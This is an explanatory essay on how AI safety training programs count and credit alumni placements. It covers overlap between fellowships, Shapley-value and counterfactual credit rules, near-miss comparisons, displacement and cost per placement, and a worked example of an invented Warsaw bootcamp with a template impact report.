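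ERA looks like a feeder program, since twice as many of its fellows did another fellowship afterwards as had done one before. At MATS, more fellows had done another fellowship before than did one afterwards. Talos has a high share both before and after, though with 20 people out of 62 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 45%. Other programs therefore probably also count some of the 58 placements that Talos reports.

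Clay also counted direct moves between pairs of programs, in either direction. The most common pairs were MATS with SPAR and GovAI with ERA, at 13 moves each. There were nine moves between MATS and AI Safety Camp, seven between MATS and ARENA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos.

People who appear twice are hard to count, even for someone looking for them. The rows for the nine fellowships add up to 665 people, 18 more than the total, probably because some people are in two rows. Others seem to be missing from a row they belong in. Clay lists only four IAPS alumni who did another fellowship, but reports nine moves between IAPS and GovAI alone.

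The true overlap is probably higher than 21.5%. Clay warns that people are less likely to list less competitive programs on LinkedIn, and the nine fellowships include no bootcamps or reading groups. Overlap should be much higher for regional feeder programs, because other programs encourage applicants to attend them first. MATS advises applicants to strengthen their profiles through programs such as ARENA, ML4Good and SPAR, and ML4Good prefers people who have already taken a course. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, a post by the director of another training organization, sketches a path through a university group, BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS before the first research job, so all five could count the same person as a placement.

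A person can even appear twice in one program's count. A commenter on Clay's post found that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. A program that adds up its cohorts without checking names will count those people again.

Clay's post also estimates that around 80% of all the alumni still work in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly during a summer project, using AI tools and personal judgment, and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication. In a reply on the EA Forum, Clay admitted to having no formal definition of working in AI safety and to "eyeballing it a bit". Clay also estimated that about 30 alumni (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

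The dataset's incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for the 80% figure than the definition is. Clay thinks the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. If they cover half, a rate of 80% among them could mean anything from 40% to 90% among all alumni. A commenter pointed out that the dataset has 218 people from MATS, which claims 446 alumni, and that those who left the field may no longer list the program. The 80% figure is a poor benchmark for a regional program, but the overlap figures are useful as a minimum.

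### Rules for sharing one placement

Suppose many people like Dorota could attend any combination of the three programs, and their chance of entering the field depends on the combination as follows.

| Programs attended | Chance of entering the field |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Reading group only | 0.20 |
| Bootcamp only | 0.20 |
| Fellowship only | 0.40 |
| Reading group and bootcamp | 0.40 |
| Fellowship and either of the others | 0.60 |
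| All three | 0.90 |

Together, the programs raise a person's chance of entering the field from 0.10 to 0.90, a gain of 0.80. No program gets credit for the remaining 0.10, because one person in ten would have entered the field anyway.

One way to divide the gain is to credit each program with the amount the chance would drop if that program disappeared and the other two stayed. Without the bootcamp, the chance falls from 0.90 to 0.60, so the bootcamp's removal figure is 0.3. The reading group's is also 0.3, and the fellowship's is 0.5. These add up to 1.1, more than the 0.8 that the programs achieved together, because the programs work better in combination and each removal figure includes that benefit.

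The Shapley value avoids this. Programs are added one at a time, and each program's credit is what it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Reading group | Bootcamp | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading group, bootcamp, fellowship | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reading group, fellowship, bootcamp | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Bootcamp, reading group, fellowship | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
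| Bootcamp, fellowship, reading group | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fellowship, reading group, bootcamp | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fellowship, bootcamp, reading group | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every row adds up to 0.8, so the averages do too. The top row is the order in which Dorota actually attended the programs. Using that row alone would give the fellowship too much credit, because it came last and could build on the other two.

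Simpler rules need less information, and each suits a different kind of program. The row for Dorota's own shares assumes she gives 10% of the credit to the reading group, 30% to the bootcamp and 60% to the fellowship.

| Rule | Reading group | Bootcamp | Fellowship | Total | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to all | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Programs whose alumni attend many others |
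| All to the first program | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Reading groups and introductory courses |
| All to the last program | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Fellowships in the hubs |
| Equal shares | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.8 | Short programs that add little |
| Dorota's own shares | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.8 | Recent and memorable programs |
| Drop if one is removed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Programs that nothing else can replace |
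| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Programs with close substitutes, compared with removal |

Most published alumni counts give full credit to every program a person attended, which inflates the total far more than the removal figure does. The first-program and last-program rules are easy to apply but arbitrary, and the last program isn't always the most advanced. One alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey was working on an AI Safety Camp project and had just finished an introductory fellowship, so the last-program rule would give MATS no credit for that person. Equal shares give a weekend workshop as much credit as a six-month fellowship, and an organization could raise its share by splitting one course into two.

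Self-reported shares of credit add up only if someone asks about all the programs at once. Each program usually asks only about itself, so Dorota could tell each of the three that it deserves half the credit. It would be better to ask her to divide 100 points among everything that helped, including friends, books and her own efforts. Her answer would still have the weaknesses of any self-report. According to an analysis of a 2025 survey that asked MATS alumni how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills and 30 a stronger résumé. But alumni can hardly know how much weight the next program or employer gave to each line of their résumé.

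### What the numbers would take to estimate

Nobody has estimated a table of chances like Dorota's for real AI safety programs. Three programs have eight possible combinations, and the five on the path from university group to MATS have 32. Measuring a chance near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 people for each combination, so even three programs would need several hundred. Some combinations may be very rare, since few people reach a selective fellowship without doing another program first.

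Selection would also distort any comparison between the groups, since people who attended all three programs had passed more rounds of selection than those who stopped after a reading group. Admission lotteries at each stage would solve this, but they would have to run for years to cover every combination of programs.

The hardest thing to estimate about a feeder program is how much it helps people get into the next program. The example assumes that Dorota could have attended the fellowship without the bootcamp. If the fellowship would have rejected her without the bootcamp, she would have had only the reading group, and her chance would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.20. The bootcamp's removal figure would then rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and its Shapley value from 0.2 to 0.38, while the fellowship's Shapley value would fall from 0.4 to 0.23.

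A bootcamp in Warsaw or Manila could be a modest help or the most important step, depending on what a later fellowship's selectors would have done if the applicant hadn't attended. Organizers can at least ask the selectors, and can also check whether near-miss applicants to the bootcamp reached similar fellowships as often as alumni did.

The shares also depend on whom the evaluator counts. No program could have placed Dorota if she hadn't done the work, so the evaluator could reasonably count her as a fourth party. She would then get 0.45 of the 0.90, and the reading group, bootcamp and fellowship would get about 0.12, 0.12 and 0.22. Her employer and the programs' funders could ask for shares too. Comparing programs by a cost per placement that uses Shapley values therefore means little unless they all chose the parties in the same way.

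### The argument over Shapley values

Writers in effective altruism have argued about these rules for years, mostly using examples of donations. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups share what they produce together. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, parties who contribute equally get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and a party's share of several separate projects combined is the sum of its shares of each.

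Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that these properties make the Shapley value a better measure than removal, which can give too little credit as well as too much. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so removing either would have changed nothing, and removal gives each of them zero credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half. The same could happen with two similar bootcamps. If attending either one raises a person's chance by 0.4 and attending the second adds nothing, then for someone who attended both, removal gives each bootcamp zero and the Shapley value gives each 0.2.

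Sempere also worried that donors who try to maximize removal figures will choose badly. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. Each can claim all 15 units from the joint project, because it would fail if either withdrew. Both therefore prefer it, although the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. By Shapley value, each would get 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects.

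*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* went further, defending the Shapley value as a tool for cooperation and calling it "indisputably" the right way to think about such cases. That is too strong, because the best choice can change once somebody has committed money. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back, Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund something else and produce 10. Her Shapley values are still 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the alternative, so following them would lead her to the worse choice.

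Several people who replied to Savoie made a related point. One argued that removal figures were never supposed to add up, because each measures the effect of a different removal. In Dorota's case, removing either the reading group or the bootcamp lowers her chance by 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 0.5, from 0.90 to 0.40. All three figures are correct, but it is a mistake to treat the sum of the first two as the effect of removing both.

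In another reply, someone at 80,000 Hours thought it was uncommon for several groups to all be indispensable, because the people one group helped would often have found another route without it. 80,000 Hours rarely claimed more than 30% of the credit for a career change, and most often assumed that it had brought the change forward by six months to four years. Most programs publish full counts instead, but if they were all that cautious, their combined claims for a career change would seldom exceed 100%.

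A third critic wanted to drop the idea of credit. Their organization had asked policy groups how much credit they deserved for a new policy and couldn't interpret answers such as "40%". Asking when the policy would have passed without the groups' work worked better. Training programs that measure acceleration in months already avoid the word "credit" this way.

### What a funder needs for the next grant

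A funder deciding whether to renew one grant usually needs the removal figure. Suppose the reading group and the fellowship will continue either way, and the funder could instead spend the bootcamp's money on something that adds 0.25 of a person to the field for each participant like Dorota. Closing the bootcamp would lose 0.3, so the switch would result in a net loss of 0.05 per such participant. If the funder compared 0.25 with the bootcamp's Shapley value of 0.2, the switch would wrongly look like a gain.

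The removal figure is also easier to measure. A lottery or a good near-miss comparison estimates what one program adds while all the others keep running, so nobody has to estimate the chances for every combination of programs. The estimate averages over participants who did and didn't attend other programs, which is what a funder of the whole program wants, but it doesn't correct for displacement.

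The removal figure can mislead a funder who is deciding about several programs at once. Closing either of the two interchangeable bootcamps alone loses nothing, but a funder who looked at the two figures separately might close both and lose the whole 0.4. A funder can also make the opposite mistake. In another reply to Savoie, two charities each spend $6, and together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. A donor who gives $6 to the second charity gets a good deal if the first will spend its $6 regardless, but a donor who has to pay for both spends $12 to raise $10.

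Coefficient Giving supports many of the programs on a typical path, so it often faces the second kind of decision. It should compare the combined effect of a group of programs with their combined cost. A small donor to a single camp in Singapore can usually take the other programs as given. Shapley values are more useful for looking back, for example when several funders want to share the cost of a path fairly or compare the track records of programs that did similar work.

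### Shared records

Funders need to know how many different people a set of programs has placed, whatever rule they prefer for dividing credit. Programs can work this out without exchanging names if each asks its alumni which other programs on an agreed list they attended. Each program then counts a placement as one if the person attended no other program on the list, a half if they attended one other, and a third if they attended two. In the example with 30 placements and 16 people, each program would report 5.33, and the three reports would add up to 16. These fractions prevent the total from counting anyone twice, but they don't measure what each program contributed because they divide credit equally.

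Programs should also publish how many of their placed alumni attended no other program. Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports university groups, recently found around 80 people who had gone into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after its programs. An AI agent searched for them, and staff checked each one by hand. Kairos attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work, partly because many of the people had attended only Kairos programs. That is relevant evidence, but Kairos doesn't say how many people this was, and the 13 moves Clay found between MATS and SPAR suggest that MATS also counts some of the 80. Attending only one program also doesn't show that a person needed it to get the job.

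Organizations currently share records mostly to recruit people, and they do it by hand. In *Someone needs to fix talent*, a director describes asking another organization for its list of applicants who had agreed to share their details, searching the list manually and exporting the suitable names. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek suggests a common database of promising candidates whom programs had rejected. It could also make near-miss comparisons easier by showing which other programs those people later attended.

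Kairos is piloting a broader, consent-first database, called Talent Commons, with several training organizations in the United States and expects to open it to many more. People will be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it and opt out at any time. Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations*, a job advertisement, names MATS, GovAI and Horizon as the kind of programs that would use the database to share leads. Its main purpose is hiring, but Kairos hopes that others will build on it, perhaps with a system for tracking the impact of training programs.

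If that happens, a single record for Dorota could replace her three entries. But people who leave the field have little reason to keep a profile in a database meant for recruiters, so placement rates based on it could be too high. Programs would need to keep an anonymous count of everyone they admitted, including those who opted out. Kairos would also hold the data that funders might use to compare its programs with others, which is a good reason to let an outside evaluator do the analysis.

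Regional programs would gain most from joining the database early. A reading group in Kraków may never hear what happened to someone who left three years ago, while a fellowship in London can easily see that its alumni got jobs nearby. If the database covers only the larger programs, it will record Dorota's career as starting in London.

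## From a headline count to a defensible estimate

Applying every correction to an alumni count can shrink it to about a tenth of its original size. Suppose a bootcamp in Warsaw has admitted 100 people in five cohorts of 20, at a total cost of €150,000. Its organizers count anyone in full-time, paid AI safety work 18 months after admission. Ten of the 100 already had such work when they applied, and all ten still have it and answer the follow-up survey. Of the other 90, 54 answer, and 30 of those 54 now have such work. The organizers can truthfully report that 40 of 64 respondents, or 62.5%, work in AI safety.

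### The Warsaw bootcamp, step by step

Leaving out the ten people who were already in the field brings the count to 30 of 54, or 56%. The organizers then search for the 36 people who didn't reply and find 27. Only six of the 27 (22%) work in the field, so the people who answered the survey were more likely to have entered it. The other nine remain unknown, so 36 to 45 of the 90 newcomers have entered the field. If the nine resemble the 27, two of them work in the field, and the best guess is 38.

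Next, the organizers trace 50 applicants who narrowly missed admission and were also new to the field, and find that 14 (28%) now work in it. At that rate, about 25 of the 90 alumni would have entered the field without the bootcamp, so the bootcamp added 11 to 20 people to it.

Those people attended an average of one other program each, so splitting the credit equally leaves the bootcamp with 5 to 10. Only a funder adding up results from several programs needs this step. A funder deciding whether to renew this bootcamp should skip it.

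Finally, the organizers ask employers about the runner-up. Half would have hired someone just as good, which leaves 3 to 5 people.

| Stage | People | Out of | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 40 | 64 respondents | €3,750 |
| Leaving out people already in the field | 30 | 54 respondents | €5,000 |
| Adding people found by searching | 36 to 45 | 90 newcomers | €3,300 to €4,200 |
| Subtracting those who would have entered anyway | 11 to 20 | 90 newcomers | €8,000 to €14,000 |
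| Taking half the credit | 5 to 10 | 90 newcomers | €15,000 to €28,000 |
| Subtracting jobs that someone as good would have filled | 3 to 5 | 90 newcomers | €30,000 to €56,000 |

Program costs should be compared at the same stage of adjustment. Arb Research's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher from AI Safety Camp does not adjust for displacement, so the closest equivalent here is €8,000 to €14,000. Comparing Arb's estimate with the last row would make the bootcamp look far worse than it is.

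BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* has a real count that shrinks in a similar way. It reports 123 alumni in the field, of whom BlueDot credited 20 to its course. BlueDot didn't go on to correct for other programs or for runners-up.

A report should state where entrants live alongside the estimate, because some funders care only about central Europe. Suppose 18 of the 36 known entrants live in the region and 18 have moved to a hub. To estimate the bootcamp's effect on the region, compare the 18 who stayed with the near-misses who work in the field and live there. If six of the 50 near-misses do, about 11 alumni would have done the same without the bootcamp, so it added seven people to the region. Halving the overall estimate of 11 added people would instead give five or six, because it ignores where the near-misses live. A funder with worldwide aims would have no reason to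 subtract anyone for moving.

### Which assumption matters most

Applying all the corrections to the best guess of 38 entrants leaves 3.2 people. The table changes one assumption at a time. The range for near-misses is the 95% margin of error on 14 out of 50, while the ranges for credit and jobs are guesses.

| Assumption | Range | People left after all corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Share of near-misses who enter the field | 16% to 40% | 5.9 to 0.5 |
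| The bootcamp's share of the credit | 25% to 75% | 1.6 to 4.8 |
| Share of jobs that someone as good would have filled | 25% to 75% | 4.8 to 1.6 |
| Unknown alumni who are in the field | 0 to 9 | 2.7 to 5.0 |

The near-miss rate affects the estimate most. It is also the only assumption in the table that could reduce the estimate to zero, which would happen if 42% of near-misses entered the field. The organizers could learn more by tracing more near-misses than by spending a week looking for the nine unknown alumni.

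Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the bootcamp may have added anywhere from −4 to 34 people, instead of 11 to 20. After the corrections for credit and displacement, the range becomes −1 to 9. Tracing 100 near-misses instead of 50 would narrow the uncorrected range only to about −1 to 32.

The organizers have decent evidence that the bootcamp added people to the field, but very little about how many. They would do best to lead with two measured numbers, the 40% to 50% of newcomers who entered the field and the 28% of near-misses who did. The estimate of 3 to 5 added people depends on a convention for assigning credit and on what some employers think they would have done, so it is useful for a funder's calculations but too sensitive to those assumptions to be the headline.

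### Whether a small program should spend time on this

Evaluation takes time that organizers could spend running programs. When a commenter on Laura Thomas-Walters's audit suggested that MATS admit one round of fellows at random, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected, partly because he thinks AI that matches people at most work is probably only a few years away, so every cohort matters. The results MATS cares about most, such as new organizations and leading research roles, take 6 to 18 months to appear, a long wait if the field has only a few years. Kidd would still welcome an AI safety equivalent of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and MATS is updating its own impact analysis. But he expects qualified evaluators to be hard to hire, because experts disagree about basic questions, such as whether training models on human ratings has made AI safer or more dangerous. A commenter on *Red Teaming CEA's Community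 Building Work*, writing from experience at the research institute QURI, also found that funders were positive about public evaluations but thought strong evaluators were hard to find.

The delay is a serious problem for a new program but not for one with past cohorts. People admitted to a bootcamp in spring 2025 reached the 18-month mark in autumn 2026, so the organizers can look them up now. Thomas-Walters told Kidd that the urgency is a reason to prefer retrospective studies, since they don't make any cohort worse or require mentors to take fellows they didn't choose.

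The shortage of experts matters less for counting alumni than for judging their research. With patience and a clear definition, staff can find out whether each of 90 people works in AI safety. A program with two staff shouldn't try to judge whether that work makes AI safer, because that takes expertise.

Kidd also pointed out that Coefficient Giving has reviewed MATS in detail without publishing the results. Regional programs probably get much less scrutiny. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the 11 staff on the funder's team for this area gave away an average of about $14 million each in 2025. A team that busy is unlikely to investigate a €30,000 camp as closely as MATS. Some of the team's evidence on careers is also private, because it can't share the written answers to its surveys. It found some respondents through organizations that run such programs, and without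 those answers an outsider can't fully check how it corrects for that. Publishing results would let applicants and other donors judge the programs for themselves.

Short-term measures can mislead. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92% of fellows had changed their career plans in ways they expected to do more good. Impact Academy also surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants, and 71% of those who answered said the same. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit, who thought it was obvious that the programs work, would rather pay a talented manager to improve a short-term measure than pay an analyst. A manager trying to raise the 92% would have been working on a number that was high even without the program.

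Impact Academy made this comparison with the equivalent of about two full-time staff. It offered rejected applicants a $20 gift card and got 14 replies, so the cards cost about $280 for a program that spent almost $230,000. Staff scored everyone's expected career contribution and found the rejected applicants' total 40% lower than the fellows'. This main result is shaky because the fellows' published scores cover 25 people, apparently including four who dropped out, while Impact Academy scaled the rejected group to 21. The gap per person is 30%. Impact Academy acknowledged that it was biased and would have liked to outsource the work. Because it published the scores, an outsider can at least correct the comparison.

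An evaluation can also change what a program does. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes courses that encourage talented British teenagers to think about how to do good. In 2023, Leaf and Michael Noetel compared accepted and narrowly rejected applicants to a residential program three months later, adjusting for differences between them. Leaf found some positive changes, but fewer than it had hoped for given the cost. It stopped prioritizing residential programs and expanded its online ones, which in early 2024 cost about £250 per person who completed the full fellowship. Satisfaction scores alone probably would not have prompted this change. Still, three months is too soon to judge a teenager's career, so Leaf could have been wrong to make it.

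More rigorous studies don't always give clear answers. Animal Advocacy Careers ran two preregistered randomized trials, one of hour-long career advice calls and one of a nine-week online course, but warned that methodological difficulties kept the results from being very conclusive.

It is reasonable to allow about 17 hours to track one bootcamp cohort. That includes two hours to set up the records, seven to look up 20 alumni and 20 near-misses at ten minutes each, four to chase people who don't reply, one to email employers, and three to write up the results. At €35 an hour, tracking the Warsaw bootcamp's five cohorts would cost about €3,000, or 2% of its budget. Tracking is also modest work compared with choosing participants. Two people spent two weeks evaluating applications to BlueDot Impact's 2022 course, while one person could look up all 342 people it accepted in about a week and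 a half, at ten minutes each.

Spending 2% of the budget breaks even if it has a one in ten chance of leading to a change that makes the program 20% more effective. The Warsaw bootcamp might not have that good a chance on its own, because its results are too uncertain to show which changes would help, but ten programs that pool their results might. A program with one or two staff should therefore keep good records and publish its counts, but leave the full estimate to someone who can combine results from several programs.

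Programs that can't wait 18 months could add a faster measure. Kidd suggested having experts rate the research that fellows produce by the end of a program. Progress in job interviews is another early sign. In its 2024 survey, MATS found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. If organizers asked both fellows and near-miss applicants about this after six months, they could compare the two groups early and check the result against jobs later.

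### What Coefficient Giving has said about standards

Pooling only works if programs count the same things, and their largest funder is in a good position to require that. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced about $13 million for 28 organizations that help people into high-impact careers, after an open call that drew 474 applications. The most common grants went to career advice and fellowship programs in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland, most of them with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving judged these programs by how many career changes they could bring about for their cost. In the same announcement, it raised the idea of clearer standards for monitoring outcomes. Until it has such standards, an applicant that counts every further fellowship as a career change may look cheaper per career change than one that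 counts only jobs.

Basnak (2025), in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP*, had already mentioned the idea for organizations that raise money for charities, after finding that they estimated their counterfactual impact in many different ways. Fourteen months later, the funder was still only considering it.

Some funding is available for this work. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists research on evaluating giving and careers as one of the four areas its effective giving and careers fund supports. One of the 2026 grants will help the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in governments of poorer countries, measure its long-term effects on careers and institutions. The fund is separate from the capacity-building team that supports MATS and BlueDot, so AI safety programs may see no change unless both teams adopt the same standards. In the meantime, regional programs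 can agree on definitions among themselves and ask the funder to accept them.

### A minimum package

The hours below are rough, and assume that organizers already have a spreadsheet of participants and permission to contact them.

| Program | Before it starts | Afterwards | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer reading group | Fix the list after three meetings and collect personal email addresses | Send one message after a year and publish the number known to have gone on to something, without a percentage | 3 hours a round |
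| Bootcamp or part-time course with one or two staff | Record what people do now and what they would do without a place, and keep all scores | Trace alumni and near-misses at 18 months and publish the counts | 17 hours a cohort |
| Program with about six cohorts a year | The same, and publish definitions in advance | The same, with an outsider classifying the jobs and one analysis across all cohorts | 120 hours a year |
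| Fellowship with paid posts | The same, and record who pays for each post | The same, plus a question to each employer at the time of hiring and a check after the paid post ends | 40 hours a cohort |

An organizer with time for only one of these tasks should ask participants, before the program starts, what they are doing and what they plan to do next. The organizer can look up their current jobs years later, but by then it is too late to ask what they were planning before they came.

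A fellowship, or a group of bootcamps sharing the cost, should also pay for an outside assessment every few years. Five programs splitting the price AI Safety Camp paid would spend $2,000 each.

### A one-page report

Organizers can copy the left-hand column below. The right-hand column shows the invented Warsaw bootcamp's answers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Cohorts covered | All five, each checked 18 months after admission |
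| What counts as a placement | Full-time, paid AI safety work |
| People admitted | 100 |
| Already in the field when they applied | 10, left out of the rows on alumni below |
| Replied to the survey | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Outcome known from any source | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| In the field now | 36 known, 45 at most (40% to 50%) |
| Of those, in posts the program pays for | None |
| In further training, not counted as placed | 7 |
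| Where the 36 live | 18 in the region, 18 in a hub |
| Other programs they attended | One each, on average |
| Near-misses in the field | 14 of 50 (28%), traced in the same way |
| Difference between alumni and near-misses | 12 to 22 percentage points, or −4 to 38 with sampling error |
| What employers would have done | 10 of the 20 who answered would have hired someone as good |
| Total cost, including salaries | €150,000 |
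| Who did the work | Staff traced people, and an outsider classified their jobs |
| Changes since the last report | None, first report |

A program that hasn't measured something should keep that row and write "not measured" in it. A new bootcamp will have to do this for most rows, but a funder can then see what the organizers plan to find out and ask for it in the next grant report.

For an advertisement or a donation appeal, the Warsaw organizers could shorten the page to two sentences: "Of the 90 people we admitted who were new to AI safety, at least 36 were working in it 18 months later. Among applicants we narrowly rejected, 14 of 50 were doing so."
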